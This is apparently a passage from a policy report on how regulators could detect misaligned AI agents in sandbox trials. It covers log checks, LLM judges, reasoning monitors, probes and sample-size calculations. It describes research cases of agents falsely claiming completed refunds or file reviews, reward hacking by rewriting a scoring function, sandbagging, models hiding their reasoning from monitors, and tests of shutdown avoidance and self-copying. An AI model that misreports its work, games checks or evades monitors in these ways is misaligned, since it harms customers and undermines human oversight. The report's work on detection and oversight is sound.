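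### How often agents report work they haven't done

The refund example is realistic. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed runs on a benchmark that tests agents on tasks such as refunds and cancellations. The agent claimed success in 616 of them, or 36%, and admitted failure or handed over the task in 753. The other 361 were ambiguous. The study classified closing messages by their wording, so in some of the 616, the agent may have truthfully described one action in a run that failed for another reason.

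In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) compared agents' reports with their logs. They asked 12 models to review collections of files in five scenarios, such as a security audit. They counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the model. Agents still left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those runs the final report was misleading. In most of the misleading reports the agent claimed a complete review, and in the rest it didn't mention the unread files.

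Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the faults researchers had planted, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%. More capable models weren't more honest about incomplete work.

These rates come from five deliberately demanding tasks and shouldn't be applied to refunds. The method transfers more easily because it doesn't require anyone to infer what the agent intended. Smyth and colleagues compare the agent's report with its log, and a bank or shop could do the same with payments.

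Some false reports can be detected only by checking the real effects of the agent's work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that raised a service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000, then told the user to refresh the page to see everything. The agent had changed the default, but the page still requested 100 results. If an agent reports issuing a refund, the equivalent check is whether the money left the account.

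The agent's later actions can also help distinguish a mistake from deception. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent clicked a "Pay" button and claimed to see a confirmation that never appeared in its tool output. It then added the booking to a calendar. This looks more like a mistake, because an agent hiding a failed payment would have less reason to schedule the booking.

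A deployer should record an agent's action separately from the agent's report of it. A log with only one label for "refund failed" would not distinguish an agent that admitted the failure from one that concealed it. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of risky agent behaviour, labels the action and the report separately.

In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 679 user reports, or 10.3%, described agents giving a false account of their own actions. One user discovered only later that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged. User reports can't show how often false accounts go unnoticed.

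### How LLM judges and reasoning monitors work

Nobody can read every log in a large trial, so firms use LLM judges to look for suspicious cases. For refunds, a judge could use the transcript and the tool log to check, for example, whether the agent claimed an action that the log doesn't contain. A reasoning monitor does much the same but also reads the model's written reasoning.

To measure a judge's accuracy, people label a set of cases themselves. Suppose they find 100 false refund reports and 1,000 accurate ones, and the judge flags 80 of the false reports and 50 of the accurate ones. Its recall is 80% and its false alarm rate is 5%. The firm can catch more false reports by lowering the score needed for a flag, but this will also produce more false alarms.

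In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested judges on logs that human reviewers had labelled in 2025 for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the best judges caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. In one easy case, OpenAI's o3 rewrote the function that scored its work so that it always passed, and every judge recognised this as reward hacking.

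This is encouraging, but testers had typically produced the sandbagging by telling a model to underperform and then deleting that instruction from its reasoning. Spontaneous sandbagging may look different. Hall and Thompson conclude that the judges are extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but don't seem suitable when catching nearly every case is very important. In a large trial, even a 5% false alarm rate can produce too many flags to check.

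Judges do much worse when a case requires technical expertise. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used a jury of three OpenAI models to assess other models' analyses of security flaws. The jury received the code, the written reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. It labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses from three models as incorrect, a recall of about 12%, and marked many others as partly correct. A stricter version of the jury accepted almost nothing as correct.

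The jury's agreement with human labels was between 0.16 and 0.29 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between two human experts was 0.56. The human labels were therefore imperfect too, so a firm should have at least two people independently label some of the same cases.

The gap between these studies probably reflects a difference in how hard their questions were. A judge can recognise an agent rewriting its own test more easily than it can find a subtle error in a security argument. Checking a refund claim against a payment log should be one of the easier tasks, while deciding whether a mortgage recommendation is misleading may well be one of the harder ones.

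Judges can also be too easily persuaded. METR relied heavily on AI models to read about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI agents that had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. It warned that GPT-5.6 Sol often "uncritically" adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing. If an agent confidently explains in its transcript why a refund must have gone through, the judge may accept the explanation.

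One remedy is to have ordinary software establish the facts. In the file-review tests, a program worked out which files the agent had read, and the judge only had to decide what the final report claimed about them. The shop could similarly have a program check the payment ledger and use a judge to classify what the agent told the customer.

People also need to label a random sample of the conversations that the judge didn't flag. A firm that reviews only flagged conversations can measure how many flags were wrong, but not how many false refund reports the judge missed.

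### Does written reasoning reflect what drives a model?

A model's written reasoning only partly reflects what drives its behaviour. Researchers call the reasoning "faithful" if it matches the internal computation that produces the answer, and "monitorable" if a monitor can use it to detect a particular behaviour. Reasoning can have either property without the other. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which plausible reasoning omitted or misrepresented the factors that produced the answer.

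In their own experiment, they found some connection between what a model wrote and the verdict it gave. They identified a pattern in the model's activations associated with writing that it had found a security flaw, then suppressed that pattern. This changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns. The written statement was therefore related to something that influenced the verdict, but in most cases suppressing the pattern did not change the verdict.

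In a second experiment, models received a hint about the answer from a supposed authority. A monitor correctly identified which answers had changed, but a simple rule based only on the final answers did equally well, so the test didn't show that reading the reasoning had helped. In a sandbox, it would be easy to mistakenly credit a reasoning monitor for catching problems that a tool log alone would have revealed.

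A model's reasoning should be most informative on hard tasks, where the model has to work through the problem in writing. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore measures whether a person can follow the reasoning and whether it includes every step needed to reach the answer. But *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found monitoring failures in small models that followed a hint when they reasoned in writing but not when they answered directly.

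The evidence is also getting weaker as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how well models can reason without writing their reasoning down and how well they can control what they write. Models reasoned better without writing when they had better base models or certain design changes. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written data could increase their control over what they write. Both measures are imperfect, but OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning.

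The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the GPT-6 Astra system card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models. The news site Transformer describes a test in which researchers told models to answer a question while reasoning about something else, and only Astra succeeded. A model with this ability could write harmless reasoning about a refund while working out how to avoid paying it.

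Regulators should treat incriminating reasoning as strong evidence of misalignment and clean reasoning as only weak evidence against it. If the shop's agent wrote nothing about the failed payment, investigators would have to rely on the tool log.

### What activations and training records add

Activations could reveal things a model hasn't written down. Researchers often study them with a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise a pattern in activations. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking and that probes detect it quickly enough to use in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so independent tests of its probes on customer-service agents would be valuable.

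Anthropic has tried translating activations into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports training one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. A good reconstruction means the description preserved much of the information. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method found cases where the model appeared to believe it was being tested but didn't say so in writing. The training doesn't directly reward accurate explanations, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

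Probes can also seem more informative than they are. When Li, Ma and colleagues trained probes to detect steps in a model's security reasoning, classifiers that used only the text did about as well. Before demanding access to activations, a regulator should ask how much a probe reveals beyond the transcript.

The training history is more useful than a deployer's logs for finding a cause. Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations for why a model falsely claims to have completed work. The developer may have used graders that couldn't tell finished work from a convincing report, so the model learned to write convincing reports. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that finishing the work and claiming to have finished it always occurred together, and the model learned to make the claim instead of finishing the work. A deployer's logs would look the same in both cases. The developer could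 distinguish them by checking whether false reports had ever earned high scores during training.

OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to graders rewarding attempts that looked successful, and later rewarded models for admitting failure on impossible tasks. The newer GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of the file reviews they didn't complete. Regulators therefore shouldn't accept a developer's description of a remedy as evidence that the remedy works in a particular product.

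Training records also help an investigator judge how far to trust a model's written reasoning. According to *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), badly designed rewards can make reasoning less useful to a monitor. Researchers also worry that developers might accidentally let graders see the reasoning, since a model might then learn to write whatever earns a good score. A regulator should ask whether graders saw the reasoning before relying on a monitor that reads it.

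### How OpenAI monitors its own agents

Developers can combine all these layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a monitoring system for the company's internal agents. It starts with activation probes, followed by a model that reviews the agents' work, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and a human response. This order presumably lets checks that need few resources cover a large volume of work and reserves the more demanding ones for suspicious cases. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

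OpenAI tests its internal agent monitoring system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current internal traffic. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports gaps in the coverage of an earlier version.

A typical sandbox participant couldn't build all of this, but it could copy the basic arrangement. The shop could have a program compare every refund claim with the payment ledger, pass the mismatches to an LLM judge and send the most serious cases to staff. It could use the activation probes only if the developer provided them.

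### Who holds each layer

| Layer | Who usually holds it | What a deployer may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes and complaints | Deployer | Problems that customers don't notice |
| Transcripts | Deployer | Conversations it has deleted |
| Tool logs and real effects | Deployer and the firms that run its tools | Confirmation from outside systems, such as a bank |
| Written reasoning | Developer, and sometimes the deployer | The full text, if the supplier returns only a summary |
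| Activations | Developer, or anyone who runs an open-weight model | All of them, if it uses the model through an interface |
| Training history | Developer | Almost everything the developer hasn't published |

Recording the first three layers takes little help from the developer. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes commercial platforms, including LangSmith and Datadog, that record tool calls along with a model's inputs and outputs. But firms adapt these platforms differently, so two banks' logs may be hard to compare. A regulator could fix this by specifying a few common fields, such as the action requested, the response, the claim made to the customer and the effect confirmed later.

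Access to written reasoning depends on the supplier. OpenAI's interface offers only summaries, while the interfaces for Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3 expose the full reasoning, according to *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026). Li, Ma and colleagues warn that a summary may leave out a model's doubts and corrections, and make its reasoning seem more coherent than it was. In the refund case, a summary might omit the line where the model noticed that the payment had failed.

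Activations are even less accessible. *Beyond Training* (2026) found no vendor that offers activation monitoring through its interface. A deployer that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can examine the activations, but it would need specialist staff. Testing such a model instead of the one the firm intends to sell also wouldn't establish how the firm's product behaves, because the two may misbehave differently.

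Suppliers may change a model without notice, so the deployer should log the model's version name with every call. It could also ask the model the same hundred test questions each night, since a sudden change in the answers might reveal an unannounced update.

### Keeping records without exposing customers

Full transcripts are the most useful general record, but also among the most sensitive. A customer may mention an illness or a debt while asking for a refund. European data protection law limits how long firms can keep such information, as does the AI Act's deletion rule for data reused in sandboxes. TORTUS avoided the problem by storing no clinical data from its shadow run, but this means nobody can recheck the results.

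Privacy-preserving analysis is a partial answer. Software inside the firm examines the conversations and passes on only totals, general descriptions or excerpts without identifying details. The medical dashboard discussed at the MHRA workshop works somewhat like this. Each hospital has a local version, and an external version shows anonymised data from several sites.

This approach suits the refund case. A regulator could use the case number, the type of claim, the payment system's response and the ledger entry to work out how often the agent falsely said it had paid, without reading customers' messages. The approach suits a mental-health chatbot less well, because whether a reply was manipulative may depend on exactly what the user had said.

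The analysis also has to cover the right questions from the start, because a regulator that holds only totals can't go back and answer new ones. A reasonable compromise would be for the firm to keep encrypted transcripts for a fixed period and run new checks on them at the regulator's request. The firm could keep technical logs without personal details for longer. It would have to explain both retention periods to customers at the start.

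### What access a regulator could require

A regulator could make access to records a condition of joining the sandbox, which would be simpler than demanding them after something goes wrong. The terms could require every participant to provide complete tool logs, the instructions given to the model and a way for officials to request randomly selected conversations. Random selection matters because a firm that chooses its own examples may leave out the puzzling ones.

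For products that can send money or affect someone's health, the regulator could also require an agreement with the developer. The developer would give notice of model changes, keep the model's full written reasoning for the trial and let officials inspect flagged cases. It would also disclose whether training had rewarded unsupported claims of success or let graders see the reasoning. To protect trade secrets, officials could view sensitive material on the developer's premises.

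Developers have already given outsiders this kind of access. METR (2026) received GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning for a pre-release evaluation. For the study of OpenAI's monitoring, Rein and Kaufman had three weeks of access to the company's internal code, documentation and monitor settings, and interviewed about a dozen staff. These arrangements are better examples for a sandbox to follow than the summaries ordinary customers receive.

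The terms of publication need more care. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. A regulator could let a developer remove trade secrets and security details, but the regulator should keep the final decision on what to publish about a product's behaviour. Otherwise the developer could delay or soften a finding that other deployers of the same model need.

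Strict terms might discourage firms from taking part, especially small ones that can't negotiate with a large developer. The regulator could negotiate standard terms once with each major developer and apply them to every participant using its models. If a developer refuses, firms that use its models could still join with only the first three layers, and the exit report should state that nobody could examine the model's reasoning, activations or training.

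## How long and how large would a trial have to be?

A trial can reveal common kinds of misbehaviour within a few thousand interactions, which a busy chatbot handles in a couple of days. Detecting behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 interactions requires several hundred thousand, far more than most published sandbox trials have included. A longer trial helps mainly by providing more interactions, although some problems take time to develop.

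### The basic calculation

Suppose a shop's agent falsely reports a refund in a share p of its interactions, and the monitor flags a share r of those false reports (its recall). Each interaction then has a probability pr of producing a flagged false report. If interactions are independent, the chance of no detection in n interactions is (1 − pr)^n, so the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − pr)^n.

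For that chance to reach 95%, (1 − pr)^n has to fall to 5%. When pr is small, this happens at about n = 3/(pr), because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An 80% chance of detection requires only about 1.6/(pr) interactions, and a 99% chance requires about 4.6/(pr).

If the agent makes a false report in one interaction in 1,000 and the monitor catches every case, a trial needs about 3,000 interactions to have a 95% chance of detecting at least one. If the rate is one in 100,000 and the monitor misses half the cases, it needs about 600,000, which would take 300 days at 2,000 interactions a day. Either trial would produce three detections on average.

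The same reasoning gives an upper limit on the rate of events when a trial finds none. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact limit after n cases as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n. If a perfect monitor had found no deception in TORTUS's 580 real notes, the result would have ruled out only rates above about 0.5%. If the monitor had been able to catch only half of deceptive notes, the limit would have been about 1%.

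Drug regulators already require the 3/n approximation, called the rule of three, for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The rule also applies to subgroups. A trial with 600,000 interactions might include only 300 with customers in serious debt. Even if a perfect monitor found nothing in those 300, regulators couldn't rule out that the chatbot misleads such customers in just under 1% of interactions.

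*Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a painkiller study designed to include 1,250 patients. If none had liver problems, the researchers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. Utah's first two phases for Legion also cover 1,250 prescription requests, 250 in the first and 1,000 in the second. If physicians found no deception in those requests, the state could put the same upper limit on the rate of deception, provided the physicians would have recognised every case.

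The painkiller study also included a comparison group, because about 16 patients were expected to have liver problems anyway. A trial that looks for deception needs one too, because a chatbot will give some wrong dates by mistake. The comparison group could be customers who ask about refunds only out of curiosity.

Utah's pass mark for Legion is also less strict than it looks. It allows four disagreements in the first 250 requests, or 1.6%, but with so small a sample the true rate could be as high as about 3.6%.

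### Unknown behaviours and precise rates

The 3/(pr) rule assumes that the monitor is looking for the right behaviour. When nobody has described the behaviour yet, a single example will probably look like a glitch, so reviewers need several before they notice a pattern.

Williams and colleagues calculated how common a new kind of misalignment had to be for their audit of GPT-5.4 to detect it. They assumed the audit would detect a new kind once it appeared at least ten times in their sample. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and wanted no more than a 5% chance of missing any of them. Each kind therefore had to be common enough to appear about 20 times on average, which meant a rate of at least 0.003% in a sample of about 700,000 conversations from two weeks of ChatGPT use.

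On the same assumptions, finding an unknown behaviour takes about 20/p interactions, nearly seven times as many as finding a known one with a perfect monitor. With a perfect monitor, a trial of 3,000 interactions would probably detect a known behaviour that occurs in 0.1% of interactions, but would be more likely than not to miss an unknown one that occurs in 0.3%.

Measuring a rate precisely takes even more data. *How many to sample?*, a guide to monitoring animal welfare, calculates sample sizes for problems that affect 1% of cases. About 300 cases are enough for a 95% chance of seeing the problem once, but showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 1.1% typically takes 29,799. A regulator should therefore decide before the trial whether it needs to detect a behaviour or measure how common it is.

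### False alarms in a large trial

The number of false alarms grows with the size of the trial, even when the behaviour is very rare. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the 600,000 interactions in the earlier example would produce about 600 false alarms for three true detections. Checking them at ten minutes each would take about 100 hours. At the 5% rate that Hall and Thompson used in their tests of judges, there would be 30,000 false alarms, which would take one reviewer about three years to check.

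A more sensitive monitor can shorten the trial but greatly increase the number of false alarms to review. Suppose the shop could set its monitor to catch either half the false reports with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, or 80% of them with a rate of 5%. The second setting would reduce the trial from 600,000 interactions to 375,000, but raise the number of false alarms from 600 to 18,750. The first setting would usually be better, unless each extra interaction put a customer at serious risk.

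A monitor can look much more precise on a benchmark than it will be in use. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) explains that benchmarks contain far more misuse than real traffic does. In the earlier example, a judge correctly flagged 80 false refund reports and wrongly flagged 50 accurate ones, so about 60% of its flags were correct. If only one report in 10,000 were false, about one flag in 600 would be correct.

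It therefore makes sense to start from the number of alarms that staff can check. If they can review 20 out of 2,000 interactions a day, the shop can tolerate a false alarm rate of about 1%. Some judges can't reach the required rate at any threshold. If a judge gives its highest possible score to 2% of harmless interactions, even the strictest threshold will flag that 2%. The shop could find this out by running the judge on old conversations before the trial starts.

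Calculating the size of a trial also requires an estimate of the judge's recall, the share of false reports it catches. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) measures how often monitors miss permission violations, sycophancy and specification gaming, which is close to reward hacking, so it could supply a first guess. But an average can be misleading, because a judge with a recall of one half might catch half of every kind of false report, or every invented refund and no invented delivery dates. In the second case, extending the trial would never reveal the invented delivery dates.

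### When interactions are not independent

Conversations with the same customer tend to be similar. Suppose one customer in 1,000 writes in a way that always causes the chatbot to mislead them. A trial of 3,000 conversations, each with a different customer, would have a 95% chance of including at least one such customer. If the 3,000 conversations came from 100 regular customers, the chance would be less than 10%.

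Statisticians correct for milder clustering by dividing the number of interactions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of interactions per customer and ρ measures how similar one customer's interactions are, usually from 0 to 1. With 30 interactions per customer and a ρ of 0.1, 3,000 interactions provide about as much information as 770 independent ones. A trial should therefore report the number of customers as well as the number of interactions.

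Rare triggers also increase the number of interactions a trial needs. Suppose a chatbot gives false refund dates only when more than $1,000 is at stake, and then only 10% of the time. If one conversation in 500 involves that much money, the chatbot gives a false date in one conversation in 5,000. Even with a perfect monitor, the trial would need about 15,000 conversations for a 95% chance of detecting at least one case. If the trial limited refunds to $500 to protect customers, the trigger would never occur, and the trial could not detect the behavior however many conversations it included.

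Long tasks yield few observations. An agent that spends a week on each insurance claim, one at a time, completes 26 in six months. It makes more sense to count claims than the thousands of steps the agent may take, because each step depends on earlier ones and goal drift can take dozens of steps to appear. If none of the 26 claims showed drift, the regulator could rule out only drift rates above about 11%. With 20 such agents working in parallel, the trial would cover 520 claims and could rule out rates above about 0.6%.

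A few runs can reveal behaviour that occurs in most runs. The first phase of Project Vend was close to a single month-long run, and it was enough to show that Claudius gave discounts generously.

### Model updates can restart the count

An update to the underlying model can make much of a trial's evidence out of date. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT, including disallowed content, and found that the rates of 11 changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Replies that misstated what a tool returned or invented a result ("lying about tools") rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000. Replies that asked for needless confirmation instead of completing the task ("confirmation hacking") fell from 45 to 18 per 100,000.

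The 300-day trial described earlier would probably span several updates. The GPT-5.1 conversations in the study spanned only 28 days before GPT-5.2 replaced it in the sample. At 2,000 interactions a day, a sandbox trial would collect 56,000 in that time. If its monitor had a recall of one half and found nothing, the firm could rule out only rates above about one in 9,300.

The earlier evidence still has some value, because nine of the 20 rates changed by less than a factor of 1.5. But it can't rule out behaviour that the update introduced, such as the calculator hacking that first appeared with GPT-5.1.

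A firm could avoid the problem by keeping the same version of the model throughout the trial, if its supplier allows this. The regulator would then get a clear result, but about a version that customers might soon stop using. The firm could instead replay its saved conversations through the new version, as OpenAI does. Replaying would restart the count without adding another 300 days. It would work well for single replies, but couldn't show how an agent would behave over a week-long claim.

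Showing that an update changed how often a model misbehaves takes more data than finding the misbehaviour once. Suppose the old model misled one customer in 1,000 and the new one misleads two in 1,000. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, the firm would need about 23,500 interactions with each version, even if its monitor made no mistakes. Checking a few hundred conversations after each update would catch only a much larger change.

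### How current trials compare

The GPT-5.4 figures provide plausible rates for several kinds of misalignment. In the table below, the small trial has 100 interactions a day or one long-running agent, and the large trial has 2,000 interactions a day or 20 agents. The calculations assume that OpenAI's measured rates are the true ones and that the trial's monitor catches half of the cases. The last three rates in the table are assumptions.

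| Behaviour | Rate | Number needed | Small trial | Large trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming to have finished work it hasn't | 259 per 100,000 replies | 2,300 replies | 23 days | 2 days |
| Lying about tools | 207 per 100,000 replies | 2,900 replies | 29 days | 2 days |
| Calculator hacking | 35 per 100,000 replies | 17,000 replies | 170 days | 9 days |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 32 per 100,000 replies | 19,000 replies | 190 days | 9 days |
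| Claiming to be working in the background | 8 per 100,000 replies | 72,000 replies | 2 years | 36 days |
| Goal drift in week-long tasks | 1 in 100 tasks | 600 tasks | 11.5 years | 30 weeks |
| Planned deception | 1 in 100,000 interactions | 600,000 interactions | 16 years | 300 days |
| An extremely rare failure | 1 in 10 million interactions | 60 million interactions | 1,600 years | 82 years |

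The measured rates come from consumer conversations, so a bank's chatbot may behave differently. OpenAI's graders could also read the model's written reasoning when looking for misalignment, but many deployers can't. Lacking access to the reasoning may matter less than expected. When Williams and colleagues forecast misalignment rates from public conversations, their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.5 with the reasoning and 3.1 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

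Six months, the usual length of an FCA trial, is long enough to find several kinds of misalignment if the firm looks for them and keeps good logs. A small trial could find false claims about completed work within a month. But a firm would need about 3,300 interactions a day to reach 600,000 in six months.

Extending a trial helps less than enlarging it. If the Airlock's trials ran for 12 months, the upper end of its experts' range, instead of six, the lowest rate they could rule out would fall by half. Ten times as many consultations each day would reduce it to a tenth. The AI Act can allow a year of testing outside a sandbox, which would be enough to find planned deception at the assumed rate only if the product had about 1,600 interactions a day.

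A regulator could also combine several firms' trials. Ten firms with 2,000 interactions a day each would reach 600,000 in a month. This works if the firms use the same model and the behaviour comes from its training. If only one firm's instructions lead the model to mislead people, the combined results could be falsely reassuring, because the other nine firms' results would dilute the evidence.

Even a very large trial should last several weeks. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although changes to ChatGPT's instructions may explain some of this. A shop that ran its whole trial in November would miss the rush of returns after Christmas. Clinicians also become complacent only over time, however many notes they review in the first week.

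### Learning more from a small trial

The most efficient way to study a rare trigger is to create it. Testers could write conversations involving refunds of more than $1,000 for the chatbot that lies about large refunds. The chatbot misleads 10% of such customers, so about 30 independent tests would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one lie. Reaching the same chance with ordinary conversations would take 15,000 of them.

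Testers can also use planted cases to measure the monitor's recall. If they insert 20 false refund reports into the logs and the monitor flags all 20, they can be 95% confident that it catches at least 86% of similar cases. If it flags 100 out of 100, that minimum rises to 97%.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) cautions that finding a failure is different from estimating its probability. To estimate how many people the chatbot misleads, the testers would still need to know how often real customers ask for large refunds. A model may also recognise the planted conversations as tests and behave better in them.

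Reviewers could instead focus on real conversations where misbehaviour seems more likely. Suppose 60 of 600,000 conversations contain a false refund report, and half of these are among the 12,000 in which the customer later wrote back. The rate in that group is one in 400, so reading about 1,200 randomly chosen conversations from it should be enough to find a case. Finding one in the full set would take about 30,000. To estimate the overall rate, the reviewers would also have to sample the remaining conversations and weight the results.

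Testers can also ask the model to answer the same message many times. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) warns that evaluations with only one or a few answers per input can give a false sense of security. If a chatbot gives the wrong refund date in four of 1,000 answers to the same question, a single answer will almost certainly look fine. Repeated answers show how the model handles that question, but they don't replace a varied set of customers, just as 30 conversations with one person don't count as 30 people.

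Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used repeated answers to predict failures at a larger scale. They call the chance that a given query produces the behaviour its elicitation probability. Most queries have a very low one, so much of the risk comes from the few with the highest. Their method works as follows:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability, p, of each query in a test set of perhaps 1,000.
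2. Convert each one to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line and extend it to estimate the highest score in a much larger set.

As a simplified example, suppose that among 1,000 refund questions, the highest elicitation probability is 1% and the tenth highest is 0.1%. A line through those two points predicts that the worst of 10,000 questions would mislead customers about 5% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 13% of the time. The shop would therefore have reason to worry even if it had never seen a question that regularly produced a false answer.

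Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for help making dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Of all their forecasts of the worst query, 72% were that close. Underestimates give false reassurance, and the method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

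They also tried the forecasting method on misaligned choices, using 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. When none of the tested instructions had produced the misaligned choice, the forecasts of how often untested ones would do so were typically off by a factor of about 11. The simpler model was typically off by a factor of more than 10,000.

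These results are promising for sandboxes, but the model is now old, and an answer to a multiple-choice question may not match what an agent would do. The forecasts rely on the ten highest scores, so one unusual query can change them considerably. They also assume that future queries will resemble the tested ones. A shop's forecast based on ordinary refund questions might be badly wrong once customers learned how to get the chatbot to promise them money.

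Repeated sampling can also require a lot of computing. Measuring a probability of 0.1% reasonably well takes several thousand answers to the same question. Jones and colleagues suggest ending the sampling early for queries that are unlikely to be among the riskiest, since only the highest scores affect the forecast.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, which reaches rare behaviour in stages. It starts with randomly generated prompts, keeps those that produce the most extreme responses, and searches for similar prompts that produce even more extreme ones. If each of three stages keeps the top tenth, the final group represents about one prompt in 1,000. The method estimated the probability of severe behaviour with as few as 200 evaluations.

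This approach would be harder to apply to deception. Eshra and colleagues studied excessively long and repetitive responses, which are easy to measure on a scale, whereas a refund date is usually either right or wrong. They also drew their prompts from an artificial distribution, and say their probabilities shouldn't be read as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. A regulator could use such figures to compare two models under the same conditions, but not to predict how many customers a bank's chatbot would mislead.

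Forecasts may be most useful when a firm wants to expand its trial. Jones and colleagues suggest updating them during deployment to estimate how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk. A bank that had handled 900 conversations could forecast the worst response it should expect in 9,000, then check the forecast when it reached 9,000 and before it expanded to 90,000. If the worst response was much more likely to mislead customers than forecast, the regulator would have a good reason to delay the next expansion.

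## Would the findings reach the regulator, and what could it learn by other routes?

A finding of misalignment would reach the regulator reliably only if the sandbox's terms gave officials direct access to the logs. Otherwise the regulator would depend on the firm to report it, and a firm has reasons both to report and to keep quiet. Regulators can learn more about the underlying models from government testing institutes and developers, but those sources rarely cover the finished product that a customer or patient uses.

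### What a firm risks by speaking up

Suppose that two months into a trial, the shop's staff discover that the agent has told 30 customers about refunds it never sent. They could send the refunds, rewrite the agent's instructions and call the episode a software fault. Or they could tell the sandbox authority that the agent may be deceiving people to close cases.

A firm could lose money by telling the authority what it found. The authority may suspend the trial, in which case it must inform the AI Office. The firm's customers could claim compensation, since participants in EU sandboxes stay liable for damage. Deirdre Ahern, a law professor at Trinity College Dublin, argues in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* that authorities could also declare a firm in breach of the law even where the AI Act exempts it from a fine. She expects some firms to hesitate to show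 trade secrets to officials who may also be dealing with their competitors.

Participants also want a good exit report, because the bodies that later check the product must take it "positively into account". The report doesn't certify that the product complies with the Act, which Ahern thinks may put firms off applying. Some scholars would like it to carry a presumption of compliance. That would probably attract more applicants, but they would also have more to lose by admitting to odd behaviour during the trial.

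A firm that expects awkward results can stay out of the sandbox. It can test on the public without one, or pay a private company for a similar service that doesn't expose it to officials. Once technical standards are ready, following them will give the firm a presumption of compliance, which a sandbox can't. Ahern cites anecdotal evidence that large firms with good advisers may prefer these routes, but the evidence is thin, and Barclays, Santander and UBS have all joined the FCA's live trials.

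### What might make a firm candid

The protection from fines helps because it applies only to participants who follow the sandbox plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. A firm that disguised deception as a glitch would struggle to claim good faith. But the shop's main worry is probably compensation, which the protection doesn't cover. Ahern suggests requiring participants to insure against losses to third parties. Insurance would make it cheaper for the shop to admit to the 30 missing refunds, although its next policy might cost more.

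Some firms also join to hear bad news early. Ahern notes that they may fear missing a risk that a court or regulator later judges foreseeable. The shop has a commercial reason too, since customers who don't get their money will go elsewhere.

This reason no longer applies when misaligned behaviour is profitable. An agent that talks customers out of valid claims saves the shop money and may produce few complaints. Firms are therefore likely to be least candid where the regulator most needs them to be, so random checks of the logs matter most for products whose misbehaviour would be profitable.

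The way an authority organises its staff could make firms more open. appliedAI Institute for Europe's *How can AI regulatory sandboxes realise their potential under the AI Act?*, which draws on interviews and on sandboxes in six countries, recommends separating the people who run a sandbox from those who police products on the market, on the grounds that the caution of ordinary enforcement is incompatible with open experiment. The two teams would still need to agree in advance which findings the sandbox staff must pass on, or a serious warning might not reach the people able to act on it.

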